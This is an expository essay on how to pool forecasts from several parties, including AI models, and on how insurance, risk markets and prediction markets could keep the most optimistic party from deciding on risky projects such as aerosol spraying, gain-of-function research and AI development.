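*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the geometric mean is sensitive to forecasts near zero, which is its main weakness for this purpose. If the most optimistic nation says 0.01% instead of 1%, the geometric mean of odds drops from 5.2% to 2.1%, while the arithmetic mean barely moves. An optimist who is sure enough can therefore bring the pooled figure below any limit, which recreates the unilateralist's curse.

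The arithmetic mean lets one member block a project by reporting a very high risk. In a group of five, a single estimate of 100% keeps the mean at 20% or more, so the group would reject any project whose maximum acceptable risk is below 20%. One extreme estimate can't move the median past the neighbouring estimate, so the median is the safest choice where members may be wildly overconfident or dishonest.

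### Extremizing

Forecasters who reach similar conclusions from different evidence should together be more confident than any of them is alone. An average can't reflect this, because it always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. Extremizing is meant to correct this by pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by multiplying the average log odds by a factor γ greater than one.

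*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives a second reason for doing so. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors in a forecast near either end tend to push the average towards 50%. This doesn't affect the median.

The right γ depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. For two forecasters and a prior of 50%, Tammet and colleagues show that γ should be 2 if their evidence is independent and 1 if it is identical. In an example where both forecasters saw one shared observation and each also saw a private one, the best value was 1.2, but no single value was right for every case.

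Extremizing can be hazardous with rare disasters because it normally pushes forecasts away from 50%. With γ at 1.5, the five nations' pooled forecast falls from 5.2% to 1.3%, which makes the aerosols look much safer. But if such disasters usually happen 2% of the time, 5.2% is higher than usual, and the group should push the forecast away from 2% instead. The same γ then raises it to 8.3%, above the acceptable limit. A group that doesn't know how often such disasters usually happen shouldn't extremize.

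Forecasters can help by also predicting each other's answers. In an example from Kong (2024), *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation*, one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70% and expects the other to say 30%. The other says 30% and expects the first to agree. If one of them has all the other's information and more, it must be the first, so 70% is the better forecast. Kong shows that for two forecasters with independent evidence, asking for these predictions cuts the worst-case squared error, measured against the best possible forecast, from at least 0.0225 to about 0.0026.

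### Which formulas forecast best

Much recent evidence comes from AI language models, since researchers can put the same questions to many of them. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) pooled forecasts from 15 models on 94 yes-or-no questions that were settled after the models' training data ended. It compared pooling methods by Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The arithmetic mean scored 0.313, the median scored 0.343, and the geometric mean of odds did worse than both.

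That ranking may not carry over to better forecasters. All these averages did worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25. The models were badly overconfident, which favours whichever formula stays closest to 50%. A formula with weights fitted to 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. Its weights tended to be larger, whether positive or negative, for models whose errors differed from the rest, and were almost unrelated to individual accuracy. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights.

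In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker AI forecasters could match the strongest one in their group. When forecasts were combined using weights fitted to past questions, 28% of 1,121 pairs matched it, compared with 6% for the simple mean and 5% for the geometric mean of odds. The fitted weights didn't have to add up to one, so they could also correct forecasts that were too high overall. Using more than two or three forecasters brought little further gain. Learning the weights therefore matters more than choosing between averages if a group has a long record on similar questions, which a group deciding on the first release of aerosols does not have.

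The squared error of the mean equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* to explain the value of disagreement. If the true value of the aerosols is −1, the five nations' average squared error is 1.34 and the variance of their estimates is 1.25, so the squared error of the mean is 0.09. The mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average, but a single member can still be closer to the true value, as the nation at −0.9 is here. Douven warns that the identity doesn't prove that more varied groups are more accurate, since adding a wild guess increases both the average squared error and the variance.

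In their own test, Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts from five AI models on 113 questions. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy, but leaving it out worsened the best combination's score more than leaving out any other model, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. They chose that combination from 101 candidates using the same questions they scored it on, so the optimizer's curse applies to its score too.

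### Pressure to agree

The people or systems in a group may be less independent than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three AI models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, three forecasters provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Part of the correlation arises because, when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong together. Still, five governments that each consulted one of these models would have much less independent evidence than five that didn't.

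Pressure to conform can have the same effect. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* complains that people worried about the curse tend to discourage the disagreement that pooling and extremizing depend on. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

The order in which people speak can reverse a decision. Suppose the nation at +1.2 presents its estimate first, and each of the others, not wanting to seem obstructive, reports a figure halfway between +1.2 and its own estimate. The reports are then +1.2, +0.45, +0.15, −0.1 and −0.45. Their mean is +0.25 and their median is +0.15, so the group sprays, and the most optimistic nation has again decided for everyone despite a procedure meant to prevent that.

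If members write down their estimates before anyone speaks, the first speaker can't influence those estimates. Giving members different evidence to start with also helps. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasting, reports that this avoids herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving everyone the same material. Discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

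## Insurance: the lowest bid or a consensus price

People who report careless numbers make a pooled estimate less accurate, but they usually lose nothing themselves. An insurer that misjudges a risk can lose a lot of money, so Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, propose using insurance to screen gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The law would make laboratories liable for any damage from an accident, even if nobody was negligent, and require them to insure against it.

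Suppose an experiment has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, so that is the fair premium, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. With the premium included, the experiment is worth funding if its results are worth $120,000 more than its other costs, but not if they are worth only $80,000 more. This leaves the insurer to assess the risk and the scientists to assess the science. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues value this division of labour because the benefits and the risks are so hard to compare. A large review for the US National Institutes of Health gave tentative numbers for the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words.

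Liability would be much weaker without insurance. A university with $100 million can't lose more than that, so it has reason to treat the expected damage as 10 instead of 100. Lawyers call such an institution judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance brings in a company with enough capital to pay the rest.

### The cheapest of five

The curse returns when the laboratory asks several insurers for a quote and takes the cheapest. Suppose five insurers each charge what they think the expected damage is, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The lowest of the five then averages

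100 − 1.163 × 20 = 76.7.

The experiment worth 80 goes ahead if at least one insurer's estimate is below 80, which is one standard deviation too low. This has a 58% chance of happening, the same as when five nations can each launch an initiative worth −1. Compulsory insurance therefore only moves the decision from the most optimistic scientist to the most optimistic insurer.

A standard deviation of 20% is also optimistic for rare disasters. If one standard deviation means being wrong by a factor of three, the lowest of five estimates is typically about 28.

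The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party (2009), a group of British actuaries, studied the effect using real quotes for household insurance. If customers always took the cheapest quote, claims would rise from 60% of premiums with one quote to 97% with 39. For car insurance, they would rise from 90% with one insurer to 123% with 51. The actuaries had no data on the resulting sales, and some customers care about more than price, so they may have overstated the losses. But on a British website where insurers bid to cover vehicle fleets, about 90% of the business went to the lowest bidder.

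### Why nobody corrects the price

Car insurers can tolerate this because they soon discover their mistakes. *Secondary Risk Markets*, a blog post that proposes a remedy, points out that car accidents are frequent, small and fairly predictable. An insurer that charges too little therefore quickly loses money and raises its prices. But one that charges 77 for a one-in-10,000 risk may never learn that its price is too low. After covering a hundred such experiments, it has a 99% chance of having paid no claims and showing a profit.

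A rival with a more accurate estimate can't correct the price either. If it quotes 100, the laboratory buys the cheaper policy, and the rival gains nothing from being right. The post calls such a mistake "inexploitable", because nobody can make money by correcting it.

The economist Edward Miller made a similar argument about shares in 1977. An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can help push its price down by selling it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Where investors can't sell short, the pessimists can only stay away, and the optimists set the price. If a company has only enough shares for a fifth of the interested investors, the most optimistic fifth will own them all. If opinions follow a normal distribution, the price will then settle 0.84 standard deviations above the average opinion. An insurance policy is a more extreme case,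 because a single insurer usually takes all of it.

Miller assumes that investors pay what they think a share is worth without asking why so few others want it. Still, some overpricing seems to last. Daniel, Klos and Rottke studied shares that were hard to sell short. Those that had recently risen underperformed by 0.75% a month for four years, beginning a year later, or about 30% in total. Those that had recently fallen showed no clear underperformance after the first year. If professional investors can leave a public price uncorrected for that long, a private premium for an event that almost never happens could stay wrong indefinitely.

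### Letting the pessimist bet

*Secondary Risk Markets* proposes giving pessimistic insurers something like a short sale. In its example, Alice wants to borrow a $1,000 camera for a photoshoot and needs someone to guarantee that she can pay for it if she breaks it. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance she will break it, and Carol thinks there is a 9% chance. Alice offers Bob $51, and he accepts because, by his estimate, he can expect a $1 profit.

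Carol thinks that a promise of $1,000 if the camera breaks is worth $90, so she would buy it from Bob for $51 and expect to make $39. If Bob knows this, he can ask her for more. At a price of $70, Bob expects to pay out $50 and Carol expects to receive $90, so each expects to gain $20. The post takes $70 as roughly the consensus price, though the actual price would depend on how much each was willing to bet at each price. A richer or more confident bettor would pull it closer to their own estimate.

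If the shoot is worth $60 to Alice, she would go ahead at $51 but not at $70. If it is worth $80, she should go ahead at either price, even though Carol thinks it's a bad idea. The insurance market changes only what the shoot costs Alice, and she still decides whether to go ahead, whereas in a decision market the prices would determine whether it happens.

To create this market, the post proposes a double bond. A regulator estimates the possible damage, X, and whoever does the risky activity, or their insurer, must put up 2X. The first X is for compensating victims. The insurer must offer the second X for sale as "synthetic risk", meaning promises that pay out if the accident happens but aren't compensation for harm. The offers cover every price from 0% to 100%.

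Bob therefore posts $2,000. He offers the second $1,000 for sale in 100 lots, one for each percentage point of risk, and each lot pays $10 if the camera breaks. The four lots between 5% and 9% cost $0.55, $0.65, $0.75 and $0.85. Carol buys them, paying $2.80 in total for a promise of $40 if the camera breaks. She turns down the next lot at $0.95 because she thinks it is worth $0.90. Carol values the promise at $3.60 and Bob expects it to cost him $2, so each expects to gain $0.80. Bob can post more bonds and sell Carol more promises as long as both want to trade. If Dan thinks Carol is too pessimistic, he can sell to her too.

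Trading of this kind would settle at about 7%, but Alice has still paid only $51. The post suggests that her contract with Bob could tie her premium to the market price, or that Bob could charge her for the bonds. A floating premium would bring back some of the uncertainty she wanted to avoid. For a one-off event such as a rocket launch, the post suggests that the customer could cancel the event if the premium rose too high.

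The scheme rewards accurate predictions, not pessimism as such. Suppose Bob and Carol end up with a $400 bet at 7%, so Carol pays Bob $28 for his promise of $400 if Alice breaks the camera. If Alice really has a 5% chance of breaking it, the promise is worth $20 and Carol loses $8 on average. If the chance is 9%, Bob loses $8 on average. But money moves reliably from worse predictors to better ones only after many bets, and for one-in-10,000 risks, Carol could run out of money before anyone knew she was right.

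### Do insurers already allow for this?

One reader of the post objected that this was just the winner's curse from auctions, and that insurers must already account for it because pricing risks is their business. If all five insurers add 23 to their estimates, the lowest quote will be right on average.

An auction experiment partly supports this objection. In *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022), people who were unsure of an object's value bid too much, as usual. When the equivalent uncertainty was about a probability, they bid even less than theory recommends, so the winners were less exposed to the winner's curse. Insurers also estimate probabilities, but they are sellers, so a cautious insurer has to quote a higher premium and risk losing the customer. The subjects were buyers, and caution led them to bid less.

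A careful insurer protects itself without protecting the public, because its rivals can still insure the risk for less. In a simulation by the Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party, one of four insurers raised its prices by 10% while the others kept theirs. Its market share fell from 25% to 8%. It shed some bad business, but its rivals took on that business at the old prices. In the laboratory example, if four insurers add 23 and the fifth adds nothing, the experiment worth 80 still goes ahead 21% of the time.

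Even when every insurer adds the right margin, the premium depends on one insurer's estimate. The table compares ways of setting it when the fair premium is 100.

| What sets the premium | Average premium | Chance that a project worth 80 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth 120 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of five estimates | 77 | 58% | 99.99% |
| Lowest of five, after each insurer adds 23 | 100 | 7% | 94% |
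| A single insurer's estimate | 100 | 16% | 84% |
| Third-lowest of five estimates | 100 | 3% | 97% |
| Average of five estimates | 100 | 1% | 99% |

The last row shows what a betting market would achieve if its price were the plain average of the five estimates. Such a market does better than shading on both kinds of project, but shading alone achieves most of the gain over the lowest bid. The case for the market is therefore strongest where some insurers don't shade.

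Large commercial risks are often insured at close to the third-lowest price without any side bets. In a subscription market, several insurers share one policy at the same price. If a broker needs three of the five to take part, the price has to be high enough for the third-cheapest to accept, just as an approval rule might require three votes. The broker can weaken this protection by asking more insurers, because with ten, the third-lowest estimate averages only 87.

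Some low bids are deliberate. The actuaries describe HIH, an Australian insurer that undercut its competitors for years because it needed cash to meet earlier losses, and eventually collapsed. They also cite a 1994 study of US liability insurance by Scott Harrington and Patricia Danzon, who found that reckless pricing by firms with little to lose did more to drive prices down in the early 1980s than honest misjudgement. Shading doesn't help against an insurer that already knows its price is too low. A bond might, because the insurer has to put up the money in advance.

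### Trouble in the market

The reader who raised the winner's curse also doubted that a side bet between Bob and Carol would affect Alice. If Bob has unlimited money, the bet need not affect Alice, because he can sell her a promise for $51 and still sell Carol as many as she wants for $70. The bet raises Alice's price only if her contract ties it to the market price, if Bob learns something from Carol's eagerness to buy, or if Bob has limited capital and can earn more by selling to Carol.

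Bob might also buy all the synthetic risk himself. He posted the second $1,000, so he would be paying himself, and Carol would find nothing for sale. The post's author conceded that this might break the scheme and suggested a tiny sales tax to discourage it. He also thought Bob would want to trade anyway, expecting to profit from Carol, but he had no good answer to why the law should then force Bob to trade. A reader proposed that whenever Bob offers Alice a rate, he must offer other insurers at least as much synthetic risk at every higher rate. Bob could then no longer keep Carol out, and he would have to be more careful about quoting 5% if a well-informed rival could immediately double his exposure.

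The bet also gives Carol a reason to break the camera. The reader who raised this problem thought the incentive would be weak as long as the synthetic risk was no larger than the real risk and the accident was reasonably likely. For a catastrophe, the stakes could be much larger and the odds much lower, which would strengthen the incentive. At 7%, Carol has to spend $70 to win $1,000, while at 0.1% she could spend $1,000 to win $1 million. The post's author acknowledges that the scheme would further strain the laws against insurance fraud.

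He regards the extra capital as the main cost. It is trivial for a camera, but suppose a rocket carrying nuclear material has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The fair premium is then $1 million. If tying up money costs 5% a year more than the money earns in reserve, keeping the second bond for one month costs about $4 million. A launch worth $3 million more than its other costs would be a good project, but the cost of the bond would stop it. *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* describes the same difficulty in ordinary catastrophe insurance, where insurers need very large reserves for the rare events they know least about.

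The regulator could require a smaller second bond, since the post doesn't insist on 2X. Most of the offers would never find a buyer anyway. Outside money might also help. Banham, an insurance journalist, reported in March 2026 that the industry was considering whether prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi could provide extra capacity for catastrophic risks. That would make them the closest existing equivalent to a secondary risk market, although they would be used to spread losses, not to correct a premium that is too low.

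### When nobody can collect

The post's author most wanted a market for risks to human survival, but says the scheme doesn't provide one. If an AI system kills everyone, Carol can't collect her winnings, so a promise to pay her afterwards is worth nothing to her, even if she is certain that everyone will die. Bob can sell such promises cheaply because he will never have to pay. The price would therefore be close to zero whatever people believed, and a developer looking at it would conclude that the risk was negligible.

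The problem also arises with disasters far smaller than extinction. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion covers an activity that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the insurer can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its expected loss is $10 million. It could charge 1% of the fair premium and still break even. The paper gives the example of a satellite company that sets off a chain of collisions and fills the Earth's orbit with debris. The company couldn't compensate the rest of the world, so it may ignore the risk because it would be bankrupt anyway, and its insurer can reason the same way.

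Holding Bob's money in escrow would ensure that he could pay what he had promised, but escrow can't cover a loss larger than all the money available or compensate people who have died. One alternative for AI would be to have companies bid for a limited number of permits to train large models, but the permits would go to whoever expected the largest profits. Another would be to require a company to buy at least six out of eleven votes. That would favour projects that looked better, but it wouldn't move money from bad predictors to good ones.

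He finally falls back on ordinary liability insurance and on bets about questions that will resolve soon, such as the outcome of a copyright holders' lawsuit against AI companies. These bets pay out, and insurers can learn from them. But insurers can learn very little about extinction from them unless the small failures they can observe are related to the large one they can't.

Sometimes experience shows how often minor failures turn into disasters. If about one in a million becomes a billion-dollar disaster, each minor failure should cost $1,000. In the post's example, a $5,000 safety measure is worth buying if it prevents six minor failures but not if it prevents four. Engineers may be able to estimate that ratio for rockets. For a kind of disaster that has never happened, somebody has to guess the ratio, and the company most willing to act will be the one with the lowest guess.

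### Dangerous research

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues anticipated several of these problems. They suggest capping liability at a fixed sum and explicitly leaving the rest to the state, because a severe pandemic could bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. They also worry that the market would be too small to cover the cost of modelling the risk, and suggest that the government could subsidise the models.

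In *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, Pielke asked a couple of leading reinsurers whether they could cover such work. They said they could, up to the point where a loss would threaten their survival. He compares the estimated $16 trillion cost of Covid-19 with the $638 billion of capital in the reinsurance market in 2022. Even if coverage were capped at that entire amount, it would cover only 4% of a similar loss. The premium would then leave out most of the expected damage from the accidents that justify the scheme.

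Insurance also works badly when nobody can trace the harm to its source. If a terrorist uses a method that several laboratories have published, a court may be unable to say which of them is liable. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore offer an alternative in which the state commissions an estimate of the risk and charges each laboratory for the expected damage. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) again propose both insurance and a state charge in *Pricing externalities to balance public risks and benefits of research*.

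The 2016 paper argues that insurers have one advantage over state assessors, which is that they lose money if they get the risk wrong, whereas a state assessor may bow to political pressure. That comparison overlooks the fact that a laboratory can pick the lowest bid from several insurers but can't shop around among state assessors. A single state assessor as accurate as each of the five insurers would let the experiment worth 80 through only 16% of the time, compared with 58% when the laboratory can choose the lowest of five bids. A state that averaged several independent assessments would do better still, if it could keep politics out of them.

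### AI insurance in 2026

Many insurers have been trying to avoid AI risk in general rather than competing to offer the lowest price for it. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies. Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies insurers with evidence about AI risks, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers were removing AI coverage from policies faster than they were adding it.

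A smaller group of insurers sells AI cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were dividing the risks among themselves. Munich Re emphasised models whose performance declines over time, Armilla emphasised false statements by models, and Coalition emphasised deepfakes. The comparison relied on insurers' public statements, so the contracts may cover less. New firms are still entering the market. Harbor, a start-up that monitors companies' AI agents and insures the remaining risk, raised $10 million in October, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026).

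Leung and colleagues single out one new obstacle to insuring AI. Thousands of companies may depend on the same model, so a single fault could produce claims from all of them at once. An insurer can't spread that risk by signing up more customers, and it needs far more capital to cover it. Another obstacle is how fast AI changes. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, warns that past losses may be a poor guide to future ones, and that developers may keep knowing much more about the risks than their insurers do.

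An insurer may therefore refuse to cover a project without having judged it too dangerous, either because it can't tell or because it couldn't afford the largest claims. Making cover compulsory under these conditions could stop good projects along with bad ones. While cover remains voluntary, developers can go ahead without it, so premiums don't restrain them. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy as much cover as they need, even for harms far smaller than the catastrophes that experts warn about.

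Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, still thinks insurers could price catastrophic risks if they took them on knowingly. His main evidence comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right. A government report from the time estimated once every 20,000. Cover priced at the government's estimate would have cost an operator a fiftieth as much.

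American nuclear operators had little chance to shop for such an estimate, because a pool of insurers jointly covers part of the risk and a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, covers another part. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) favours a similar arrangement for AI, in which the law would require cover for catastrophic risks and encourage the leading developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. The law would also forbid a developer to use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the most optimistic company would then set its own premium.

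Trout wants a single insurer mainly because it would have the incentive and the influence to make developers safer, but it would also stop developers from choosing the lowest of several bids. He expects an AI mutual, an insurer that the developers own together, to be independent enough because no one developer would control its board. That protects it against one company's optimism, but if all the developers underestimate the same risk, the mutual may well underestimate it too.

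## Prediction markets as judges of a project

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event, and its prices serve as forecasts. Unlike an insurer that AI developers own, it is open to outsiders, including people who think a project is dangerous.

### What a price measures

Suppose spraying aerosols would do one unit of good, but five units of harm if a large volcano erupts in the same decade and cools the earth too much. An exchange offers a contract that pays $1 if there is no such eruption. Someone who puts the chance of no eruption at 90% values the contract at 90 cents and expects to gain by buying it for less. Someone who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain by selling it for more than 50 cents. The price settles where purchases equal sales, and people read a price of 80 cents as an 80% chance of no eruption.

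How much each trader buys depends on wealth and on attitude to risk. A common assumption is that traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which makes them cautious about large losses. At a price π, a trader with wealth w who believes the probability is q then buys

w(q − π) / [π(1 − π)]

contracts, and a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales cancel out only if π is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

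Let the optimist, at 90%, have $300 and the sceptic, at 50%, have $100. The price is then

(300 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.5) / 400 = 0.80.

The optimist buys 187.5 contracts for $150, and the sceptic risks $37.50 on the other side. If no volcano erupts, the optimist's share of their combined money rises from 75% to 84%. If one does, that share falls to 37.5%. The price of a contract on the next decade would then be 65% if neither trader's beliefs changed. Repeated betting therefore shifts influence towards people who forecast well.

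The weighted average is only approximate, because the price depends on how traders treat risk. *Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014) models traders who care only about their expected winnings. Each trader bets everything on one side, so the price in this example is 300/400, or 75%, and would stay there even if the optimist became 99% sure.

Spraying is worthwhile if the chance of no eruption is above five sixths, or about 83%. A rule that follows the most optimistic judge uses the 90% estimate and approves the project, however little money the optimist has. At a market price of 80%, the project has an expected value of −0.2, so the group holds back. But an optimist with more than five times the sceptic's money would push the price above 83% and get the project approved.

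Real markets do give a few people most of the weight. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that 1% of accounts held 68% of the midterm betting on Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets. Siemroth argues that this can improve forecasts, because people with more at stake have more reason to gather information. But Lambert, Langford and colleagues point out in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (2014) that a well-informed trader may be too poor to move the price. A climate scientist with a modest salary would have less influence on the aerosol price than a confident billionaire.

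### How accurate are the prices?

Most of the evidence on the accuracy of prediction markets comes from elections. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) reports that in the last week of four US presidential campaigns, the small Iowa Electronic Markets missed the parties' vote shares by an average of about 1.5 percentage points, while the final Gallup polls missed by 2.1.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares markets with poll-based models over the last month of the 2024 campaign, using daily Brier scores, where lower is better. The table shows the results for Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and FiveThirtyEight's model.

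| Contests in 2024 | Money bet on Kalshi | Kalshi's score | FiveThirtyEight's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 |
| Presidential race by state | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

The market's advantage shrinks as the money at stake falls, and it reverses in the House districts, where someone who bet on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have earned 58 cents per dollar. Crane and Strumpf caution that the House sample covers only six days and is too small to show whether thin trading or a bad week explains the result.

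The national result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns one event. A score of 0.185 corresponds to giving Donald Trump a steady 57% chance, and 0.252 to giving him about 50%. He won, so forecasters who gave him a higher chance scored better. Saiegh's *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* found that forecasts derived from stock-market options beat both the polls and the prediction markets, which tended to overestimate Trump's chances.

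Crane and Strumpf's data are more useful for explaining why a market can work when its traders don't resemble the public. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to how their home areas voted.

Markets did less well in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi's price in August put one Wisconsin candidate's chance of winning at 95%, and she lost. Kalshi's founders correctly replied that 5% is not zero. A single upset can't show that a forecast was wrong, but Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal on further surprises in Brazil and Serbia. For the November midterms, *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) reports that markets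 largely beat late polls at predicting the winners of several key races. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that markets were no better than forecasting models for most of the campaign and outperformed them only near election day, when the polls were out of date.

Prediction markets have been about as accurate as panels of experts. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared an early market in economic statistics with the average forecast of about 50 professionals. Over 16 monthly reports on US jobs, the market's forecast was off by an average of 72,200 jobs and the professionals' by 71,100. A market in film awards predicted Oscar winners about as well as an expert panel did.

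Companies have had some success with much smaller markets. At Hewlett-Packard, an internal market predicted printer sales better than the firm's own process. At Siemens, a market correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline, while the usual planning tools suggested the deadline could be met. Each market had only 20 to 60 traders, and the companies had to subsidise their participation. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) adds that Google, Microsoft and several intelligence agencies also ran small trials, not all of them successful.

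Prices are least reliable for rare events, which matter most for dangerous projects. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts and found that political prices are persistently too close to 50%, so a low price there tends to overstate the chance of the event. Part of the reason may be that traders earn too little by correcting small errors. Suppose a contract on a disaster within a year trades at 3 cents, and a trader is certain that the disaster won't happen. Selling the contract ties up 97 cents for a year to earn 3, and a savings account at 4% would pay more. A price just under 4 cents can therefore persist even if the true risk is one in 10,000, as in the laboratory example, making the experiment look hundreds of times more dangerous than it is.

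A determined trader can also move prices. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed bets that moved prices in 817 markets, choosing the markets and directions at random, then recorded the prices every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading, and an outside source of probabilities such as a forecasting model. A market on the first release of aerosols might have few traders, little trading, and no outside source of probabilities.

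Some bettors try to change the result instead. *Betting on risk changes the world* (Harford, 2026) describes an Israeli journalist who received bribe offers and then death threats from people who wanted him to alter a report of an Iranian missile strike. A large sum on Polymarket depended on what he had written. Whoever measured the effects of a geoengineering project could face similar pressure.

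### Betting on what an action would do

Whether a volcano erupts doesn't depend on what the nations decide, so traders can bet on it without affecting the outcome. But the nations usually need to know what effects the aerosols would have. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets for this purpose in 1999. One market takes bets on, say, the value of future harvests if the nations spray, and another takes bets on their value if they don't. The nations spray if the price in the first market is higher. The market for the option they reject then refunds all bets.

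In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) extends this to a whole system of government, which he calls futarchy. Voters decide what counts as national welfare, elected representatives oversee how it is measured, and a policy passes if speculators expect it to raise welfare. An optimist would then have to bet enough to outweigh the sceptics before acting.

The weakness is the refunds. Suppose the coming decade is equally likely to be mild, with harvests worth 100, or harsh, with harvests worth 60. Spraying aerosols would add 10 in either case. The government has better weather forecasts than the traders, and it will spray with probability 80% if the decade will be harsh and 20% if it will be mild.

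Bets on spraying count only if the government sprays, and in that case the decade has an 80% chance of being harsh. The contract is therefore worth

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 110 = 78.

Bets on not spraying count only if the government holds back, which it mostly does in mild decades. That contract is worth

0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 100 = 92.

The prices make spraying appear to reduce the value of harvests by 14, when it actually increases it by 10. This can happen even if every trader knows the true effect. Harvests with aerosols are worth 90 on average across both kinds of decade, but a trader who paid 90 for the first contract would lose an average of 12 when the bet was not cancelled.

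The blog post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection early on, and Dynomight revived it in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Dynomight's example is a market on Tesla's share price if its board fires Elon Musk. Firing him might help the company, but it might also reveal that the chair hates him and will damage the company in other ways. Traders would then expect a low share price if he were fired, even if the firing itself was a good idea.

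In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices go wrong when the decision is based on information that arrives after traders set them. His main remedies are to let people with inside information trade and to announce a decision just before making it. In the example, if the government's forecasters knew that the decade would be harsh and could trade on that knowledge, the prices would move to 70 and 60, and the gap between them would equal the true effect.

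Another suggestion is to have the prices determine the decision, so that nobody's hidden motives can affect it. Dynomight responds with an example involving two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the more expensive contract, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin.

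Coin A is slightly better, but a trader could still pay 90 cents for a contract on B if others are likely to discover before the market closes whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. The trader makes 10 cents if it always lands heads, because its price stays high, and gets the 90 cents back if it always lands tails, because its price collapses. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed which kind of coin B was a day before closing. Until then, traders bid B far above A, though they all knew the odds. Hanson agrees that the early prices were biased, but notes that they were correct by the time of the decision. If nobody knows when a decision will come, he would hold a new market before each possible decision time, with waiting as one of the options.

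A commenter on Dynomight's post offers a different defence, arguing that refunds protect buyers of a bad action only while it isn't about to win. A trader whose own purchase would trigger the action can't count on a refund, so they have to consider whether the action is good. If this is right, the best action may still have the highest price, even though the prices of unlikely actions are unreliable.

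Changing the payouts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an exchange refunds all bets on a project if the price closes below 50 cents, and two traders each think there is an even chance of this. Both think the project has a 70% chance of success if the price closes higher. If it closes lower, one puts the chance at 40% and the other at 10%. Their overall estimates are 55% and 40%, but they disagree only about cases in which the exchange refunds everyone, so every bet is worth the same to both of them. Dynomight proves that no payout formula can make traders reveal such a difference.

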